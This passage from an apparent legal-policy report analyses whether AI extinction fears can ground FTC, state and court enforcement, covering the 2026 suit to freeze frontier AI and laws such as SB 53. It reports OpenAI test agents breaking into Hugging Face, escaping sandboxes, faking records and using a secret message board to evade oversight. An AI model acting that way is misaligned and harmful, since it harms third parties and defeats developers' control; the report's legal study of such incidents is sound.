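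Extinction would be irreparable, but that doesn't make it likely before the case ends. The Eleventh Circuit considered the same kind of time limit when it suspended the order against LabMD. The court thought it improbable that someone had taken the patients' file years earlier, left it unused, and would misuse it before the appeal ended. LabMD faced much more immediate harm, because it had less than $5,000 in cash and said that obeying the order would cost more than $250,000.

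| Test | How probable the harm must be | How near it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness, as the FTC read it in 2016 | A low probability may do if the injury is large | No fixed limit |
| Unfairness, as the Eleventh Circuit read it in 2016 | Probable or reasonably expected | No fixed limit |
| Federal standing to seek an injunction | Certainly impending, or a substantial risk | Imminent |
| Federal standing to seek damages | A risk alone is not enough | Already under way or past |
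| Preliminary injunction | Likely | Before the case ends |

The FTC can get an injunction more easily than private plaintiffs can. This is because Congress told courts to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of success, and courts have generally not required the agency to prove irreparable harm. The nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November don't have this advantage.

### The 2023 joint statement

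These tests apply to AI companies without any new statute. In a joint statement on 25 April 2023, four federal agencies wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). The agencies were the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) (Hunton Andrews Kurth). Charlotte Burrows, who signed for the EEOC, said in the CFPB's announcement (2023) that the use of AI "must be consistent with federal laws".

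The statement dealt with decisions about credit, housing and jobs, among other things. If a lender's software turns down applicants because of their race, the lender can't defend itself by blaming the software, any more than it could blame a clerk. The signatories were describing duties that companies already owed, so the statement created no new duties, and withdrawing it would leave the existing ones in place.

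It supports the critics who want governments to enforce old laws before they write new ones, at least for discrimination and deceit. It's less useful against a danger Congress didn't have in mind when it wrote those laws. A job applicant turned down by biased software can point to a statute about hiring, but no comparable federal statute covers losing control of an AI system.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. All four signatories have left office. In 2025 the White House told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the result as a dual approach, in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them.

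### Cases about present harm

Air AI sold small businesses and entrepreneurs a conversational AI product and related business opportunities. The FTC alleged that it misled them about how much they would earn, how well the product worked and whether they could get their money back. The March 2026 settlement, which the FTC submitted to a federal court in Arizona, bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without proper support. The order includes an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the defendants could not afford it and will pay $50,000.

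The evidence is easiest to see in the case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but according to Benesch, the FTC's investigation found it was 53 percent accurate, barely better than a coin toss. DiResta explains that the developers had trained or adjusted the model mainly on academic writing, while Workado claimed it covered a much wider range. The company paid no penalty, but it had to stop making unsupported claims, notify its customers and accept monitoring.

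Workado's case was about deception, so the FTC didn't have to satisfy the unfairness test in subsection (n). It had to show that Workado made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC could bring the same kind of case against a developer that makes false claims about the safety of its models. DiResta reports that a policy statement proposed by the FTC in July 2026 would treat a company as deceptive if it misrepresents how often its system gives inaccurate answers, or designs the system to serve hidden objectives. The second description wouldn't cover a goal that a model acquired by accident, but a company that knew about the goal and told customers it didn't exist would be more vulnerable to a deception charge.

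State attorneys general have pursued some of the worst harms. Several began investigating Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personalities, after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. The suit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn the child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, says the states found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company has since restricted minors' access to some features, but the states point out that a buyer could lift the restrictions.

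By October the company was bankrupt, and the states turned to the data it planned to sell. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, announced that Oregon had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the auction, planned for 1 December, of private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The monitor is a remedy of sorts, but these announcements report no penalty and no finding that Character.AI caused the child's death, and causation can be hard to prove even when the injury is a death.

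In a similar dispute, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November over sexualised images made with Grok. The states allege that the companies removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The companies' AI subsidiary blames users who misused the tool and says it tightened its protections promptly. No court has decided the cases yet.

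### An extinction claim and a break-in, element by element

The table compares the Workado case with a bare claim that AI development will cause human extinction and with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

| Element | Workado | Bare extinction claim | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force | Not to deceive customers | None written for it; unfairness comes closest | Not to use unfair practices; perhaps negligence or computer-intrusion law |
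| Named party | Workado | Several companies, some of which may not exist yet | OpenAI |
| Conduct | Claimed 98 percent accuracy | Building stronger models, which is generally lawful | Continued a test after staff had seen agents using a message board |
| Injury | Customers paid for a tool that performed far below its advertised accuracy | Everyone's death, at an unknown date and a disputed probability | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data |
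| Causation | The claim was likely to influence buyers | Five steps, the last of them untested | OpenAI's own report traces the attack to its agents |
| Remedy | Corrected claims, notices, monitoring | A halt, which would have to bind companies outside the case | Monitoring of tests, tighter containment, compensation |

The extinction claim faces problems in every row of the table, so a better probability estimate wouldn't be enough to support a case. Even if everyone agreed that the industry as a whole posed a 10 percent risk of extinction, an enforcer suing one company would still have to show how much of that risk came from the company's conduct. And if a judge stopped one developer, another might simply take its place.

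The FTC has already set aside one of its own orders because of a similar gap. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr from offering reviews. A year later, the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lifted the ban because the complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review, or given facts showing that substantial injury was likely. The chairman had earlier objected that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's view that it can't condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

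Rytr is an imperfect parallel. It concerned fake reviews, not human extinction, and the two commissioners who set the order aside also cited the White House's wish to remove burdens on innovation. A differently composed FTC had approved the ban on the same facts. But an enforcer who alleges only that a model might one day be catastrophic has likewise failed to identify an injury. The order also recognises liability for a supplier who knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people. That doctrine doesn't cover hacking, but it shows how much a case can depend on what a company knew.

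The National Law Review notes that a federal appeals court treated foreseeable harm as possibly enough to make a company's conduct unfair, in a case against Wyndham, a hotel company whose customers lost card data to hackers. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI's lawyers would say that nobody who knew about the board could have foreseen an attack on another company, and the FTC's lawyers would answer that OpenAI had already seen its agents get onto the internet during training.

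The FTC's case would be stronger than the one against LabMD in an important way, because the intruders actually got in. But Hugging Face is a business, so the FTC would have to treat it as a consumer, as it does with small firms, or prove substantial injury to the people whose data the agents obtained. Obtaining "limited private data" may not count as substantial injury. OpenAI would also argue that testing dangerous models benefits the public. That is true, but the testing could have had the same benefit with better monitoring.

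Negligence is a better fit than computer-intrusion law for a case against OpenAI. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness harmed it, whereas the main federal intrusion statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent or knowledge. A court can't convict an AI agent, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Hugging Face would also have no difficulty with standing, because its injury has already happened.

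The remedy would also have to be specific. The order against LabMD failed in 2018 because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do, as Wiggin and Dana's account of the ruling notes. An order to "keep AI under control" would fail for the same reason. It would be much easier to enforce an order to cut off internet access during hacking tests, alert a named officer within an hour when an agent gets around the block, and keep the logs for two years.

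Money would be harder to get, because the FTC usually can't collect a civil penalty for a first unfairness offence unless the company has broken a specific rule. DLA Piper (2026) describes the longer route, which involves a final order from the agency and then a second action in federal court. The FTC can, however, open a case about a practice that has already stopped, because the U.S. Code covers a company that "has been or is using" an unfair practice.

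Fear of extinction could still influence which cases an agency brings. The FTC may issue a complaint only if it thinks doing so would be in the public interest, and a commissioner who worries about AI takeover could reasonably prioritize a case about a break-in over one about an exaggerated advertisement. The agency would still have to prove the break-in, whatever its reason for choosing the case.

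### Whether talk of extinction distracts from these cases

Critics often object that any time spent on extinction risk is taken away from people such as Character.AI's young users. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated, apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

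The best experimental evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

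The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase could easily be chance. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

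One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again in the larger third study and found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so an occasional chance result is unsurprising, and the failure to replicate this one is stronger evidence than the original result.

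These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They can't show how an agency divides its budget, because a participant can rate two risks highly without giving anything up, while an agency that assigns a lawyer to one case has to take that lawyer off another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings leave open how institutions set agendas, allocate money and direct regulatory attention.

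Distraction is hard to prove partly because it has several possible causes. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. They suggest a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. But they accept that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

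Governments' discussions at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park give some further evidence. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* cites a report that the closed sessions mostly settled on nearer-term harms, although many people had expected existential risk to dominate. Max Tegmark, who had called for a pause in AI development, said at the summit that people worried about extinction needed those worried about present harms as allies. This was only one meeting, and agreement at a summit doesn't fund investigators.

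The FTC's own explanations are more informative. When it dropped the Rytr order, it cited a faulty complaint and an undue burden on innovation. According to DLA Piper, the FTC's chairman told Congress in April 2026 that cases about AI deception encourage "growth in the AI market". Officials don't always give their real reasons, but the stated pressure here comes from people who want faster AI development, which is nearly the opposite of fearing extinction. The agency also has plenty of unrelated work. The FTC (2026) told the Senate it received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 financial year.

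The timing of the state cases is also mildly reassuring. Extinction warnings were widely reported in September 2026, and in the next two months the attorneys general pressed their objections to Character.AI's sale and sued over Grok. But the Character.AI investigation began well before the warnings, so it doesn't show how many new cases the states might have opened without them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the staff hours and money that agencies devoted to each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effects of changes of government and the growth of AI.

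## The 2026 lawsuit asking a court to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California judge to bar five leading AI developers from building anything more capable than what they already had. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities as defendants. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed it for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

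The suit is a fairly direct test of the critics' claim that fear of extinction can't support enforcement. The nonprofits rely on an existing law, name the companies they say are breaking it, and quote those companies' leaders on the danger.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each adjective is a separate ground for suing. The nonprofits rely mainly on "unlawful" and "unfair" (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

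Under the unlawful branch, a plaintiff sues over the defendant's violation of some other law. The plaintiff has to prove the violation, but not that it was also unfair. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue over cigarette sales to children, even though the criminal statute against those sales gave private plaintiffs no right to sue.

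Under the unfair branch, a court may stop a practice that no other law forbids. California's courts have never settled on one test for suits between parties who aren't competitors. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some ask whether it offends a policy the legislature has already written into law, and some use the FTC's three-part test for unfairness. The choice of test could decide this case. Under the first test, a judge could give some weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, as the FTC's commissioners did with LabMD, but a judge using the second would look for a California law that expresses a policy against superintelligence.

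The state attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue under the UCL without having lost anything. Private plaintiffs could too until 2004, when voters changed the law after some lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses. Private plaintiffs must now have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice they challenge. The usual remedies are an injunction and the return of money the defendant took, not damages, and these nonprofits want only an injunction. A court can issue one against a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so plaintiffs needn't wait for the practice to begin, but they must still show that it would be unlawful or unfair.

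### Five practices and two orders

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. The nonprofits also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance, which California's Civil Code defines broadly as something that harms health or obstructs the use of property and affects a considerable number of people at once. The allegations follow that definition closely. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

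The second and third columns of the table below give an analysis of how each practice fits existing law, not the nonprofits' own counts.

| Practice the nonprofits attack | Existing law that fits best | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement of AI systems | No general ban; only the unfair branch or nuisance | In part, since AI already does some AI research |
| Developing AGI or superintelligence | No general ban; only the unfair branch or nuisance | Companies are trying |
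| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Public nuisance | Deployment has, catastrophe has not |
| Deploying systems that hack other organisations' computers | Computer-intrusion law, public nuisance | Yes |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Public nuisance, negligence | Yes, for days at a time |

The law is clearest on hacking, but even there it fits imperfectly. California's intrusion statute, like the federal one, generally requires that someone acted knowingly. The word "deploying" is also a problem for the nonprofits, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had sold them to a customer. The nonprofits could answer that a company deploys a system whenever it gives the system a task and a computer. That reading is reasonable, but it isn't the usual one in the industry.

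The nonprofits are seeking two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its most capable system on the day the suit was filed. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

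State governments have asked for less than the nonprofits. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June under a similar state law, also alleging a public nuisance. In September, Florida sought an order that would let the company develop new models only under independent supervision, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI could in principle satisfy either order and continue development, whereas the cap on capability that the nonprofits want is fixed.

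### Incidents and capabilities

The nonprofits cite past incidents, facts about present systems, and company leaders' warnings about the future, and each kind of evidence serves a different legal purpose.

The complaint opens with the incidents, which are its strongest evidence of a breach. Besides the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. The incidents also support the request for an injunction. California courts seldom enjoin conduct that has ended unless it is likely to recur, and a run of similar events at two companies makes it easy to argue that it is.

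But all five of these incidents involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A judge can't restrain Meta because of what OpenAI's agents did, so the nonprofits need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX. And the victims were Hugging Face and various public bodies, not the plaintiffs.

The evidence about present systems bears on how likely and how serious further harm is. The nonprofits describe frontier models as black boxes that their makers don't fully understand and can't reliably control. Hetzscholdt objects that they treat incomplete understanding as if it meant an inability to control. Nobody can predict aircraft, drugs or financial markets with complete certainty either, and governments allow them because people can assess and limit the risks. This comparison only partly helps the companies, because a manufacturer has to show regulators that a new aircraft is safe before it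 carries passengers. If a fix to an aircraft failed within days, as OpenAI's first fix did in July, an engineer would expect the fleet to stay on the ground. Still, the comparison is a better argument for improving tests and containment than for permanently limiting what anyone may build.

### What an executive's warning proves

The nonprofits quote at least one leader or research paper from every company they sued. Most of these statements are weaker evidence than they seem.

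Altman's and Musk's statements are the most memorable but among the weakest, because neither man was describing a product that a court could examine. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Google DeepMind made a more relevant statement in a 2025 paper, warning that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity", but "could" does not specify a probability. Mark Zuckerberg's statement is even milder and lists concerns about misuse and human control.

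In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Swenson notes that Amodei gave the other 75 percent to its going well, and Anthropic's lawyers would point this out to the judge. The 25 percent also includes bad outcomes other than extinction.

A court will usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, but admitting a warning doesn't prove it true. Amodei's 25 percent estimate has the same weakness as the survey estimates, because nobody can trace it to past cases or to a tested model. If the nonprofits called an expert to give the same figure, the companies could ask the judge to exclude it under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court told trial judges to keep out speculative expert opinion.

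A warning is still some evidence of risk, because executives see systems and test results that outsiders don't. How much it is worth depends on whether they would have said the same thing anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks the danger as likely to be serious as not. If executives would issue such warnings 90 percent of the time when the danger is serious, and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, because warnings also impress investors, then hearing one should raise the judge's estimate from 50 to

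0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent

That is a modest change, and it would be smaller if Marcus is right that doom talk makes companies richer.

The warnings are much better evidence of knowledge, which can matter a great deal in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while they knew it was dangerous. The companies' own records helped establish what they knew, but it took medical evidence to establish that lead poisons children. The nonprofits have plenty of evidence of knowledge. For hacking, they also have incident reports, which are a counterpart to the medical evidence, but they have nothing comparable for extinction.

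One of the statements could help justify an injunction. In November, in a filing ahead of its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, because investors who lose money may sue over an omission. The statement also concerns the size of the harm, not its probability. But judges traditionally grant injunctions when money paid afterwards would be an inadequate remedy, and here a defendant has conceded that there might be nobody able to pay. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to tell a judge that the danger is fanciful after warning investors about it.

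### The likely defences

Bot Mutiny reports that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies didn't immediately reply. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so none had to respond before mid-December. The defences below are therefore this report's analysis of what the companies could argue, except where a commentator has already made the point.

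Lack of standing is the defence most likely to end the case early. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threatened harms from AI. That argument would probably fail in federal court. In *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court held that spending money to protect against a feared harm didn't create standing, and in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) it said an organisation can't gain standing by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

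California's courts are more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy, and the state's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property. The organisation must have been pursuing a genuine mission that predated the dispute, and spending on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. This ruling is the nonprofits' best answer and probably explains why they sued in state court.

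The plaintiffs would still need to show what they stopped doing. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to address AI risks. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because responding to AI risk appears to be its ordinary work rather than a diversion from it. Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found that the plaintiffs lacked standing would normally have to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

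*Causation* is harder for the nonprofits to show. They have to connect both their spending and the danger to each company's conduct. Staff time spent on the Hugging Face break-in is not evidence against Google. On the danger, they argue that competition pushes every firm towards more capable AI, so each contributes to a race that none would run alone. Suing five developers together partly addresses the problem that stopping one would only let another take its place, but the suit leaves out all developers in China and any new ones elsewhere.

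The same competition has led plaintiffs to make conflicting demands. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that another group sued four of the developers in September for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down.

The cap on capability is particularly open to challenge for *vagueness*. An injunction has to specify what the defendant may not do, and "more capable" has no single meaning. A new model might be better at programming, worse at chemistry and ten times cheaper to run. The nonprofits could best respond by giving the judge a list of tests, with each company's scores on 12 November as the ceiling. That would make compliance measurable, but a company could still train a model that scored no higher on the listed tests and much higher on others. An order against autonomous AI research would be easier to police, because a court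 could check a company's logs to see whether a person or an agent launched a training run. The order would also need a rule for cases where a person approves all of an agent's suggestions without reading them.

If the court ruled in 2028, a ceiling fixed in November 2026 could also force companies to withdraw two years of products that customers had come to depend on. Each company would be held to its own best model, so whichever of the five was ahead on the filing date would stay ahead while the order lasted.

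The broadest defence is that legislatures, not courts, should decide whether to halt a technology. Hetzscholdt makes the central point that proving AI poses serious risks is different from proving that the law lets a judge suspend a whole field of development. Lawyers had expressed doubts about suits of this kind two months earlier, in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. California's appeals courts have sometimes declined to use the UCL where an injunction would require a judge to settle complicated economic policy, as in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a case about health care financing. The companies could add that California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that its lawmakers could have ordered a halt instead. They could also argue that regulators are already acting, since the FTC demanded documents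 on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

The nonprofits can reasonably point out that the legislature wrote the UCL in sweeping terms so that courts could deal with practices nobody had foreseen, and that it gave judges the power to issue injunctions. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that judges may not use the UCL against conduct the legislature has permitted, but that failing to forbid something isn't the same as permitting it. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan doesn't obviously permit it to let its agents break into other people's computers. The argument is weaker against building a more capable model, because the 2025 law rests on the assumption that this work will continue.

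### How a ruling would bear on the critique

The four nonprofits' lawsuit might lead to enforcement if a judge accepts the evidence and grants a remedy. But anyone can file a complaint, so filing one doesn't refute the critics.

The incidents support most of the argument that the companies did something wrong, while the warnings of extinction support the size of the remedy. Without the incidents, the nonprofits would have no hacked computers to cite and little to support the unlawful branch, and would be left with quotations about events that haven't occurred. They could use the break-ins alone to ask for tighter containment, monitoring of tests and outside checks, but would have much more trouble justifying a freeze on all more capable systems. Judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved, so the case looks weakest where the freeze goes beyond what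 the incidents can justify.

A dismissal for lack of standing would not decide whether the extinction argument is testable or true. An order limited to containing agents during tests would fit the critics' position, since it would rest on existing law and present harm. The critics would be shown wrong about what a court can do only if a judge froze development because of future catastrophes and the order survived appeal. That seems unlikely on the evidence in the complaint.

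Florida may get a ruling before the nonprofits do, because its motion was already pending when they sued and, as a public enforcer, it doesn't have to show that it lost money. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The motion may not have been the only reason. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

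## Laws that turn a future danger into a present duty

The nonprofits and the state of Florida want judges to apply old, general laws to a danger their drafters never had in mind. A legislature can write a duty that fits the danger, and it needs much less evidence than a plaintiff does. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Lawmakers can therefore act on the mere possibility of an AI catastrophe, and they can require something whose absence is easy to prove, such as a published safety plan.

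As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the enforcer then has to prove only that a company broke the law by publishing no plan, departing from its plan or failing to report an incident.

### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers an accident that kills 51 people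 as well as human extinction through loss of control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of a death count. Such a risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

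| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others |
| Who owes the full duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market |
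| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents | Largely the same, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
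| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

The New York legislature's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq, before Governor Kathy Hochul announced the lower figures. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final text closely follows California's.

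New York kept one requirement that California lacks. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The filing registers the developer and does not need the state's approval. The new office can also write rules to implement the Act, so New York may be able to close some gaps without new legislation. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

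### An alleged violation, worked through SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not kept the commitments in that framework, which SB 53 had made legally binding a month earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. If the attorney general took up the allegation, the case would run roughly like this:

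1. **Duty.** SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it.
2. **Party.** The state shows that OpenAI's revenue exceeded $500 million and that it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI doesn't publish the second figure, so the state would probably need a subpoena.
3. **Breach.** The state compares the framework with what OpenAI did at the launch. The Midas Project says the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI released the model without them.
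4. **Penalty.** A judge sets an amount of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe it was.

The state never has to show that the model hurt anyone or might have done. The third step is the hard part because it depends on how the framework is read. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they also tend to read an unclear law that imposes penalties in the defendant's favour. No court has decided which approach applies when a company wrote the rule it may have broken.

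The penalty is small for companies of this size. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. Fortune estimated that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties, which assumes that a court would find several violations.

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 and no lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. New York can't enforce its law until January. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers for only four months, and it tends to move slowly. It opened a case against X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. In late 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the systemic-risk duties.

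### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

California said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Yet the break-in looked like the kind of event the law was for.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Regulatory Oversight (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. The theft of a model also counts if someone is hurt. Nobody died or was injured in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

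That leaves deception, where the state's reading is open to argument. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not faked records or secret message boards. An enforcer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

California turned to older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, the same grounds the nonprofits had chosen four days earlier, and doesn't mention SB 53. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous,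 and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies are part of the framework OpenAI published, breaking them would also breach SB 53.

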